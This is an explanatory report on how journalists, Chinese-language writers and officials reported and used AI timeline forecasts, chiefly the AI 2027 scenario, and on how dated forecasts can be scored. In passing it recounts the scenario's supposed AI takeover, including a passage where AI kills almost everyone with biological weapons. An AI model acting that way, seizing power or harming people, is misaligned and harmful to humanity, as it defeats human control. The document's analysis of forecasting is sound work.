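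### The errors the authors identified

The AI Futures Project published its corrections later in January. It named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and faulted the Washington Post on some points. It sorted the mistakes into three kinds: implying that the authors had been confident about 2027, comparing an earlier estimate of the most likely year with a new number of a different type, and attributing one author's settings to another.

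#### Implied confidence

The project accused the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror of implying that its authors had been sure a milestone would arrive in 2027. The authors replied that they had never been confident of this. Lifland later recalled on AXRP that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely one, but a year can fit that description and still have a low probability.

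The Daily Mirror made the same mistake with the new forecast, promising in its headline to reveal "exactly how long is left". The headline gave readers no sign that the dates were uncertain.

#### An old mode against a new median

The second error can make an unchanged forecast look delayed. The invented distribution has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2029. If a reporter learns the mode in April and the median the following January, the forecast appears to have slipped by two years.

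The forecasters' own dates moved later, but by less than the headlines suggested. Comparing 2027 with 2034 gives a delay of seven years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, about three and a half years on the same assumption.

The 2034 date also came from running the model with every input set to its median, so it was not a median in the ordinary sense. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reported the model's dates more exactly in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence.

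These figures help explain why the Independent reported a delay of about three years and a new date of 2034 in the same sentence. A three-year delay from 2027 would give 2030, not 2034. But three years is about right for coding, because one of the two models from April 2025 had a median of 2028 for the superhuman coder and the new model gave May 2031 for a similar milestone. 一色 reported a delay of about four years, which matches the other old model's median of 2027. Both delays are defensible, but only for coding, and neither is a change in Kokotajlo's own forecast.

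#### One author's settings, another author's name

When the model first went online, its website showed dates based on Lifland's inputs. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all treated those dates as Kokotajlo's view. His own January forecast put automated coding in late 2029, not the early 2030s, and AGI in December 2030.

The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's estimate of "around 2030", then gave 2034 as the group's date for superintelligence. It did not explain that the first number was his own and the second came from a model with a colleague's settings. It also presented his words as an explanation of the December update, although he had posted them in November, before the new model came out.

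The website had an explanation at the top left of whose inputs it used. The authors still changed the default to Kokotajlo's after the articles appeared, which was sensible because he was the author named in the news.

### What the reporters got right

The press was right that the authors now expected these milestones later than they had in April 2025. Several reports also conveyed more uncertainty than their headlines did. tportal and Antena 3 both call 2027 the most likely year, and Antena 3 adds that other members of the team had later dates in mind. Both credit the Guardian, so its article probably contained the same caveat. Its headline also called the destruction of humanity only "possible". The authors' charge that the Guardian implied confidence therefore looks somewhat harsh, though a headline about a delayed timeline does suggest that the original timeline was firm.

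The Independent, tportal and Antena 3 all quoted Kokotajlo's November post, including the main correction, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". But the quotation comes well down the page, after a headline and several paragraphs about a prediction for 2027.

The authors made some of these mistakes easy to make. Their title included a year, and Kokotajlo told the country's best-known newspaper "we predict". They also conceded that comparing the old mode with the new dates was an understandable mistake, because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They noticed that people other than journalists were also confused.

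On November 22, 2025, about six weeks before the January coverage, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the front page of *AI 2027* that calls 2027 only their most likely year, "to prevent misunderstandings". It should have kept a reporter who opened the site from claiming that they were certain about 2027.

The paragraph was less useful for working out a delay because it described the medians only as "somewhat longer", with a footnote and a link to an explanation of lopsided distributions. The sentence "Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031" would have been shorter and given a reporter on a deadline the years they needed.

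Even the more careful coverage had some problems. 一色 warned readers that the new dates were representative values from a probability model and did not mean that anything would definitely arrive in a particular month. Yet the same article describes the original project as famous for the bold prediction that AGI would be achieved in 2027. 一色 also admitted that *AI 2027* had at first seemed close to fortune-telling because it named a specific year.

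Capacity's *former openai researcher pushes back agi timeline* shows how a news report can keep a forecast's caveat but distort it. The article acknowledges that the scenario allowed for uncertainty, but calls 2027 a "central estimate". Most people would take that to mean the middle of the authors' expectations, but only the mode, the single most likely year, was 2027. Capacity attributes its account of the revision to "multiple outlets", so its writer may have relied on other summaries.

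### Whether the reversal got through

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, reversing much of the delay that newspapers had reported in January. It is an open question whether the press covered this update as widely as the delay. Counting articles in the same outlets for a few weeks after each update would help answer it.

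A delay may make a better story. "Doomsayer backs down" has a clear plot, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) used a similar line in January: "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". It is harder to turn a year-and-a-half change in an estimate for automated coding into a story. But this is a guess about what editors prefer, and the count might prove it wrong.

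At least one site was still repeating the January story half a year after the reversal. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported on October 12 that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. In January, his median had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030, and 2034 was the model's date for superintelligence with Lifland's settings. He had since moved his AGI median to about mid-2029, then slightly earlier in August. The headline's date was therefore about five years later than his current median, and the headline was wrong about the direction of his latest change. The site is obscure, so this shows only that the old story was still circulating, not that most people believed it.

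The November 2026 update, which forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, quickly drew attention from bloggers and podcasters. Alex Wennerberg (2026) wrote about it the next day in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* He kept the condition that AI development stays on its current path but dropped "likely", writing that the researcher "will" arrive in 2027. He then quoted the passage in which AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, without mentioning that the scenario sets this in 2030. Someone who read only his post could easily think both events were forecast for the same year.

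Wennerberg's main complaint was the opposite of the one the authors had made in January. He thought the danger described in the report, and in a researcher's long response to it, was "buried within paragraphs of dry qualifiers". Such qualifiers protect a forecast from being misquoted, but for him they obscured the warning.

People who know the subject well also shorten forecasts in this way. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) introduced a conversation between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil on November 27. He reported that Kokotajlo saw a better than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. A few paragraphs later, Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". The first statement covers both 2027 and 2028, so it doesn't imply the second.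 Kokotajlo may well think superintelligence in 2027 is more likely than not, but the group's published range for AI that outperforms top experts before 2028 was 35–65%, and superintelligence would have to be more capable than that.

### The first Chinese-language reports

Chinese-language writers turned the 2027 scenario into a date for an AI takeover within a day of its publication, long before there was any delay to report. The outlet 新智元 (roughly "New Intelligence Era") published an article that also appeared on two mainstream platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper. In translation, its headline is that the doomsday timeline has arrived, superintelligence takes over the world in 2027, and humans become NPCs, the background characters in a video game.

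The article's timeline is less definite than the headline. It puts AGI in July 2027 and has AI still consolidating its power that December, when humans have only a few months left to control their own future.

The writer removed every reference to China from the timeline, including the theft of the American model and the race between the two countries. Some other Chinese-language writers made similar cuts, probably to avoid trouble with censors, which changed the plot a great deal but left the dates in place. Liu Wei, a blogger who did discuss the race with China, covered only the ending in which the race continues, and stopped at October 2027 in the timeline. Leaving out the alternative ending, in which the company slows down, makes the story look much more like a prediction of something unavoidable.

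Other writers hedged more. One headline said AI "may" fully surpass humans by 2027. A post on Tencent News posed the takeover as a question and called the scenario scaremongering but worth reading. The most faithful short retelling, on the programming site Juejin, kept both endings and the race with China. Its author labeled it science fiction, and it had 24 views two weeks later.

A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had far more readers, with about 155,000 views. Some contributors dismissed the scenario as "semi-science fiction" or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. One took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well. So the dramatic date did not persuade everyone, and people who read the English original could argue with the forecast itself.

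The other writers also seem to have worked from the English original and often linked to it. But several said *AI 2027* has 76 pages, when it has 71, and they often picked out the same milestones. This suggests that some also copied from one another, and a mistaken date can spread the same way.

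## How policymakers use a stated year

A member of the public can ignore a forecast that AGI may arrive in 2027, but an official may have to write a budget, vote on a bill or answer a reporter, and a named year can help with any of these whether or not the official believes it. Some officials plan around the year, some treat it as a reason to hurry, and some declare it refuted. Others cite it to support a decision they had already made for other reasons. It is much easier to show that an official mentioned a year than to show that the year changed what they did.

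### A date in a budget speech

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, came close to using a year as a planning assumption in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), given on May 20, 2025. She wanted the next EU budget to be more flexible. In the text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, she complained that 90% of the current budget was fixed from the start, in a plan drawn up in 2019 and 2020, and that less than 4% was flexible. AI was her example of what the planners could not foresee. Back then, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and she added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

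By "next year" she meant 2026, so the expectation she described had moved 24 years earlier in about five years. In that passage she gave no source for either date and didn't say how to judge whether AI was "approaching" human reasoning.

Her argument hardly depends on the date. EU budgets run for seven years, and the one she was promoting starts in 2028, two years after the year she named. She concluded that nobody can know where innovation will lead by the end of the next budget. That follows from how far the forecast had moved, and it would still follow if 2050 turned out to be right. The blogger thezvi made the opposite complaint in *AI #117*, that a flexible budget and some investments seemed a very small response if the Commission really expected this within a year.

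Other people took von der Leyen's remark as a forecast. Her word was "approach", but the Lifeboat Foundation's headline, *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*, described AI as reaching human level. Scientists also objected, and she was urged in one headline to stop overhyping AI. According to a secondhand summary, Xony's *Ursula von der Leyen on Artificial Intelligence*, a Commission spokesperson answered that the remark reflected responsible planning for rapid development and was not a firm prediction. That defense fits her budget argument better than it fits her wording, because "we expect" is how people state a forecast. Someone describing a planning assumption would more naturally say that Europe should be ready in case it happens.

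The Commission later proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034, which von der Leyen described as "more strategic, more flexible, more transparent" in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. The proposal included the flexibility she had asked for. But she had argued for it on several grounds, including how rigid the existing budget was, so the proposal is not evidence that the AI date changed anything in it.

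### The vice president's reading

US Vice President JD Vance appears to have read *AI 2027*, but he doesn't seem to have adopted its timeline. In the May 21, 2025 podcast episode *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, he told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on", though he hadn't listened to that episode. Vance gave no title or year, but Douthat's guest the week before was Kokotajlo, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), which the Times ran under a headline about "total A.I. domination" in 2027. thezvi also took Vance to mean *AI 2027*.

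Douthat asked how likely an AI-driven economic revolution was during Vance and President Trump's term, which ends in late January 2029. Vance answered that people in the 1970s predicted cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, but that there are more tellers today, doing slightly different jobs. When Douthat pointed out that this implied a relatively slow pace of change, Vance agreed. He thought truck drivers might get more sleep and higher wages, a very different outcome from the one the scenario describes for 2027.

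Vance was more worried about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots, and about waking up "very soon" in a world without cybersecurity. Douthat then asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might end up under the control of Chinese AI. The committee in *AI 2027* faces almost the same choice.

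The scenario may therefore have shaped Vance's answer, but the interview does not show whether it did. Douthat, not Vance, raised the pause and the arms race, and Vance could have worried about China without reading Kokotajlo. thezvi was encouraged that Vance had read it, which he took as proof that a long essay can reach people in power. He also thought Vance's answer about a pause was a reasonable starting position. The first point is fair, but the interview shows only that Vance read the scenario and took some of its subject seriously, and he did not link any decision to it.

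### Time left to act

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on deep learning, told members of Congress that they had "maybe a year, but not much more". He was talking about the time left to act, but a listener could easily mistake this for a forecast of AGI by about September 2027.

To set a deadline for action, a legislator has to start from the early part of a forecast's range and subtract the time a response takes. If a law must be in force within three years and needs two years to pass and take effect, Congress has one year to start, even if the forecaster's median for AGI is ten years away.

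A deadline like this is hard to check afterwards because nothing visible happens when it becomes too late to start. The absence of AGI in late 2027 would therefore not show whether Hinton was right or wrong.

The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra would address senators from both parties in an hour-long session on September 16. Outsiders can trace little of what happens in a private briefing, so the best evidence of its influence would be a senator citing it as the reason for a bill or a vote.

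Legislators can also argue for urgency without naming a year. At a House hearing on June 25, 2025, a member announced a bill with Chairman Moolenaar to stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models (U.S. Congress, 2025). The member said the bill was needed because the Chinese company DeepSeek was sending Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party and because AI was becoming more powerful. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi quotes Representative Krishnamoorthi announcing another bill, the AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. Krishnamoorthi illustrated the point with a story that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI.

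Both arguments can be made without a date. A nearer year would make both seem more urgent, although one is about winning a contest with China and the other is about holding back a dangerous product. Forecasters who hope a close date will produce a particular policy may therefore be disappointed. A nearer year had little effect on the public in Menon and Zhang's experiment, and officials who take it seriously may respond by speeding up AI development.

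### "Effectively proven wrong"

The clearest case of officials seeking to refute the claim that AGI is near came in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to a PhD-level expert in every topic. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a newsletter post excerpting an article for MIT Technology Review, describes the release as something of a letdown. The model got top benchmark scores, but the launch had technical bugs, and OpenAI cut off access to its older models but quickly reversed that decision.

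David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, responded in a post on August 9. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the next day that he wrote, "Doomer narratives were wrong." He meant a specific story in which the leading AI model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves its rivals far behind and quickly becomes a godlike superintelligence.

Sacks thought the evidence was against a rapid takeoff. The leading models had similar benchmark scores, and companies kept overtaking one another, which he said shouldn't be possible in a rapid takeoff. Models were also developing different strengths in areas such as coding and math. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, and open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. People still had to give the models goals, prompt them heavily and check their output,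 so he considered predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". He thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship, and that competition made this harder.

Sacks also hedged, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that there was no guarantee the situation would last. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted his post in full with approval. The blogger was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian.

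Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was much less careful, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

In his post, Sacks argued about how AI would develop, without naming a year. He had some evidence, since close competition among several companies makes it less likely that one of them will suddenly control everything. But in *AI 2027* the rapid self-improvement happens only during 2027, so close competition in August 2025 was compatible with the story Sacks rejected. The same competition at the end of 2027 would count heavily against it.

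#### The replies

thezvi, whose name is Zvi Mowshowitz, wrote the fullest reply, *Yes AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* (2025). His main objection was about dates. Almost nobody had given AGI a median year of 2025 or earlier, he wrote, though a few people, notably at Anthropic, had named the end of 2026. He compared Krishnan's claim to telling someone in 1911 that their 1906 warning of a growing risk of war between the great powers had been a fever dream. His other comparison was with a person in February 2020 who dismisses a warning about Covid from the previous November because nobody they know has caught it.

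These comparisons show that an early all-clear can be a terrible mistake, but not that this one was, because thezvi chose two warnings that came true and many others did not.

His second objection was that GPT-5 was a poor test. OpenAI had designed it to be efficient and had not scaled it up much. The company had also released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but only one important one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so users saw the same kind of progress in smaller steps. Prinz, a commentator whom thezvi quotes, pointed out that OpenAI could have given the name "GPT-5" to o3 four months earlier, or to a stronger reasoning model four months later. The AI safety commentator Rob Miles thought the release was roughly on trend and should not change anyone's mind much, although he found the trend itself alarming.

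Suppose a forecaster with the invented distribution used earlier, who gives AGI a 32% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, thinks a disappointing launch like GPT-5's is twice as likely if AGI is further away than that. After such a launch, the forecaster should lower the 32% to about 19%, which is a large change from one product but leaves nearly a one-in-five chance. To lower it to 1%, which might justify the words "effectively proven wrong", the launch would have to be about 47 times as likely in the slower case. A clumsy release by one company seems unlikely to be that informative.

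thezvi did concede something to Krishnan. If "imminent" meant within six months, or perhaps a year, he thought the claim was reasonable. What he objected to was the next step, in which people dismiss AGI within a very short window and then make policy as if it were decades away. He had the same complaint about a New York Times essay by the AI critic Gary Marcus, which called the chances of AGI by 2027 remote and asked for a rethink of government policy. Marcus's own estimate was about 8 to 15 years. thezvi thought that was extremely soon, and doubted that officials who read the essay would guess it.

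Obsolete interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance and found them still committed to their cause despite Krishnan's criticism. Kokotajlo called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought that even AGI within 30 years would justify having many people work on safety now. Sacks and Krishnan did not answer requests for comment.

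Russell's point holds for his own argument, but the officials had some excuse for thinking that dates mattered, because the best-known scenario had a year as its title. The evidence that summer had also shifted slightly in their favor. Most of the people interviewed said their timelines had lengthened a little over the past year, and Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2029. Krishnan could accurately have said that some leading forecasters now expected AGI later than before.

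### Decisions already under way

After GPT-5 launched, thezvi worried that a false impression of slow progress would lead the US government into bad decisions. But in *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* he argued that the launch had not caused the policies he disliked. For months, the administration had wanted American companies to sell as many AI chips as possible, and it had already agreed to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates. He thought GPT-5 was just the latest talking point for the officials who favored these sales.

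The order of events supports him. He was already writing about the Emirates deal in May, and the White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, before GPT-5 came out. So the launch can't have caused the deal or the plan.

Sacks and his colleagues may still have long believed that AGI was far off, and that belief may have shaped the policy from the beginning. A post written after the deal can't settle that, though memos or testimony from before it might. It is also unclear whether expecting AGI in 2027 would have changed the policy. An official who expected it that soon might have wanted to keep the chips at home, or might have been even more anxious for allies to build on American technology.

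### How officials hear a probability

Intelligence agencies have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. In March 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds of an attack at 65 to 35, which startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then informally polled his colleagues, who wrote such estimates for a living and had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

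Numbers remove that ambiguity, and they may also change what officials decide. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals descriptions of risky proposals, with the chances stated either in words or in numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more open to gathering further information. This result is hard to apply to AI because officials disagree about which action is risky. An official who fears losing to China may think it is riskier to slow down, while one who fears losing control of AI will think it is riskier to continue.

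The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom thezvi quotes, thinks it makes little difference to strategy whether someone's median for powerful AI is 6 years away or 15. But he thinks plans should potentially change a good deal if the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years rises from 20% to 50%. A single median year doesn't give an official that probability, and neither does a phrase like "a serious possibility", which could have meant either 20% or 50% among Kent's colleagues.

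## When a dated forecast counts as wrong

If 2027 ends without AGI, everyone who named that year will have missed the date, but how bad each forecast was will depend on the probability the forecaster attached to that year. A forecaster who names a median year expects the event to come later about half the time, so one whose predicted events always arrived by the median year would be naming years that are too late.

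### Scoring a probability

Suppose three people estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2027. A moderate forecaster uses the invented distribution and says 32%, a skeptic says 3%, and a confident forecaster says 90%. The Brier score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

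| Forecaster | Chance of AGI by end of 2027 | Score if it doesn't arrive | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 3% | 0.001 | 0.94 |
| Moderate | 32% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Confident | 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The moderate looks bad if AGI doesn't arrive, with a score about a hundred times worse than the skeptic's, but the skeptic risked a terrible score if it did. On average, forecasters score best by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 32% can expect a score of about 0.22 by saying so, 0.30 by saying 3%, and 0.55 by saying 90%, where lower is better.

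A listener may care more about whom to believe next time. Suppose the listener starts with even odds between the skeptic, who gave a 97% chance that AGI would not arrive by then, and the moderate, who gave 68%. If it doesn't arrive, the listener's confidence in the skeptic should rise to 97/(97 + 68), or about 59%. If the listener instead starts with even odds between the skeptic and the confident forecaster, who gave only a 10% chance of no AGI, it should rise to 97/(97 + 10), or about 91%. The moderate would have to miss six or seven unrelated forecasts like this one to lose as much credibility relative to the skeptic as the confident forecaster loses in one.

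Missing the year a forecaster called most likely is therefore much weaker evidence against them than missing a confident claim. In April 2025, Kokotajlo gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so a miss would give him a Brier score below 0.25. The group's November 2026 forecast could score worse, because it gives AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which would score between 0.12 and 0.42 if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

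### How people judge a miss

Most people don't grade forecasts this way. *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) reports five experiments in which participants read forecasts of floods or lava flows, learned what happened, and rated the forecasts from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely right).

In one experiment, 248 Americans read about two geologists. Geologist A gave a 50% chance that floodwater would extend 4 to 7 km from a river, and Geologist B gave a 90% chance that it would extend 2 to 9 km. The water then reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on the group, which was always outside A's range but within B's. When participants rated how right each geologist was, B averaged 6.06 and A averaged 3.17. Yet both geologists could have had the same distribution in mind, with A reporting only the middle half of it, and a 50% range should miss half the time. Participants had noticed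 the probabilities, since 87% of them said B was the more certain of the two, but they didn't allow for them when they judged who was right.

The researchers also found that where an outcome fell inside a predicted range hardly affected how correct people judged the forecast to be. They told 180 Norwegian students that one hydrologist had predicted a lake would rise 40 cm and another had predicted 20–60 cm. Students rated the range forecast about equally correct for a rise of 40, 50 or 60 cm, and clearly less correct for 70 cm. Their ratings of the single-figure forecast fell with every step away from 40 cm.

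In another experiment, students rated a wide range that contained the outcome above a narrow one that just missed it, even though the narrow range had the better central estimate. The gap in ratings was larger among more numerate students.

Teigen and colleagues point out that researchers think in much the same way when they test forecasters by counting how many outcomes fall inside their ranges. That works for a hundred ranges, because the researcher can compare the hit rate with the stated probability, but a single range gives no hit rate to compare.

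None of the experiments used dates, but a calendar year also has a definite start and end. If people treat "by the end of 2027" like the upper end of a range, AGI arriving on December 28, 2027 would make the forecaster look right, and AGI arriving a week later would make them look wrong. People might read a bare "2027" more like the hydrologist's single figure, so that 2028 would seem only slightly off. Dates are also harder to judge. Participants knew how far the water had gone, but if AGI hasn't arrived by January 1, 2028, nobody will know then whether a forecaster who named 2027 was wrong by six months or by thirty years.

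Wording can leave a forecast with no clear point at which it counts as wrong. In the last experiment, most students thought a hydrologist who expected 20–60 cm would say that the water "can" rise by 60 cm. They rated that statement as fairly accurate even when the water rose by 70 cm. Someone who says that AGI "could" arrive as soon as 2027 may likewise look right almost whenever it arrives.

### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

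A forecast can be impossible to score properly because the milestone is too vague to check, the forecaster never stated a probability, or the forecast depended on a condition that no longer holds. The first two problems affect the best-known date from an AI company.

On March 6, 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its recommendations for a national AI plan. Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and stated flatly that it "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In its public announcement of the document, Anthropic was firmer about the nearer date, writing "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

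The announcement credited this expectation to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and could also take much longer. Anthropic therefore gave the government and the public different end dates and different degrees of confidence. It had practical reasons to name a date, since it was asking for tighter chip export controls, government testing of AI models, and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

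Anthropic's definition of powerful AI is demanding but hard to test. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any digital tool that a person can, work on a task for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. By late 2026, people disagreed about whether similar milestones had passed. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* notes that many chief executives have suggested AGI is already here, though its writer thinks such talk may be premature. In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, Clark says "The singularity is here" and expects science to speed up "in the coming years". If people use terms this loosely, Anthropic's supporters and critics could disagree in 2027 about whether the same systems meet the definition.

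#### Greenblatt's reading

Ryan Greenblatt tried to prevent that in autumn 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He inferred from Anthropic's description that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research with almost no human help, at least as fast as people do now;
- do nearly all the remote work of any one company or laboratory in most scientific fields;
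- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI systems obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, although he thought "early 2027" more naturally meant the first four months of the year.

Greenblatt also had to guess what probability Anthropic meant, because it had not published one. He thought "we expect" sounded like more than 50% and "could" sounded more like 25%, and he settled on about 50%. His own estimate was 6%. If July 2027 arrives without powerful AI, someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should become about 65% confident in Greenblatt's. That figure would be 56% if Anthropic had meant 25%, and 90% if it had meant 90%.

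Greenblatt wrote that a missed 50% forecast shouldn't change anyone's mind too much on its own, but he thought it very important for the people who made it to admit that it had failed. He also gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

#### Where it stands in December 2026

Anthropic's date has not passed. To allow an earlier check on the forecast, Greenblatt worked out what 2026 would have to look like for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. He compressed the schedule in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. On the compressed schedule, AI would make research engineers at AI companies almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, and would do virtually all of their work by December. Greenblatt expected AI to make them about 1.75 times as fast by the end of the year.

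By August 2026, Kokotajlo had estimated that AI was roughly doubling the speed of coding at the leading companies, and Anthropic staff surveyed in April had reported an average fourfold speedup. Employees probably overestimate their own speedup, and Greenblatt's measure covers more than coding. Still, progress seems to have been faster than Greenblatt expected and, on Kokotajlo's estimate, slower than Anthropic's date required.

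Later evidence is also mixed. In late October, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that AI was not yet capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce their own successors. In November, the AI Futures Project's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher, and Greenblatt considers powerful AI more demanding than that. For Anthropic's forecast to come true, a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to arrive close to February 2027. The forecast looks more likely than not to fail, but it would be wrong to say now that it has failed.

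### When people act on the warning

A forecast can also fail because people acted on it. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would malfunction on January 1, 2000, because their software stored years as two digits. They spent years repairing the software, and governments spent billions. The UN's Y2K center tracked each country's readiness, and the United States and Russia worked together to keep a glitch from setting off a false missile warning. The new year began without a disaster, and many people decided the warnings had been hype.

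The Y2K warning was a conditional forecast of what would happen if nobody fixed the software. People did fix it, so the quiet new year is weak evidence of whether the warning was right. A fair scorer would count it as neither right nor wrong. The programmers can't prove they were right by pointing to the repairs, because a forecaster whose warning was baseless could do the same. Comparing repaired computers with similar unrepaired ones would test the warning.

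Governments had also become fairly confident before the date that the repairs would work. Anyone still predicting catastrophe by then was making a different and much worse forecast than the original.

AI forecasters could face a similar dispute over events in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, it halted more of the work on its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, forecasters who assumed that development would continue at full speed could say that this condition was not met.

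How well a pause in development excuses a missed forecast depends partly on how long the pause lasted. A two-week pause can explain an arrival about two weeks late, but not one two years late. If the leading developer stopped for three months, it would be reasonable to judge a forecast for the end of 2027 at the end of March 2028 instead.

It also matters which company paused, because others can continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's investor filing that Anthropic will not slow its progress on its own. ABC News, in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. If Anthropic is in the lead, OpenAI's pauses may have delayed the milestone very little.

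The excuse is also weaker for the original *AI 2027* scenario. Its authors had implied that their dates allowed for slowdowns, and they did not make those dates conditional on full speed until August 2026.

### Grading the pace of *AI 2027*

Most people will want a verdict on *AI 2027* before its last chapter is due, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, have already started grading it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and expresses each result as a pace. A pace of 100% means that progress matched the scenario. If something took a year instead of the six months it took in the scenario, the pace is 50%.

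In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the story's pace. They also judged most of the story's descriptions, such as AI agents that struggle to find wide use, to be on schedule. By July, more data had raised the preliminary figure to about 75%, and the August update gave 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging.

The results for individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

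The authors are grading their own predictions, and their choices affect the result. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the February pace came out at 75% (mean) or 84% (median). Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. A critic could reasonably argue that the published curve was the prediction.

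In August they dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The SWE-bench prediction had been much too fast, so dropping it may account for part of the improvement since February.

But the forecasters don't seem to have graded themselves generously. They made 65% their headline number when a defensible alternative was higher, and they published a spreadsheet of their predictions and results for others to check. An independent grader could repeat the exercise with fairly little effort, and the result would be more convincing.

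The pace also differs from a Brier score because it shows how far reality lags behind one story, not whether its authors gave that story a sensible probability. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's rate, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of all within 2027. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the period became mid-2028 to mid-2030. Both calculations assume that the rest of the story happens as written. Grades for 2025 and early 2026 can't test its most disputed part, the intelligence explosion.

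### How other forecasters did

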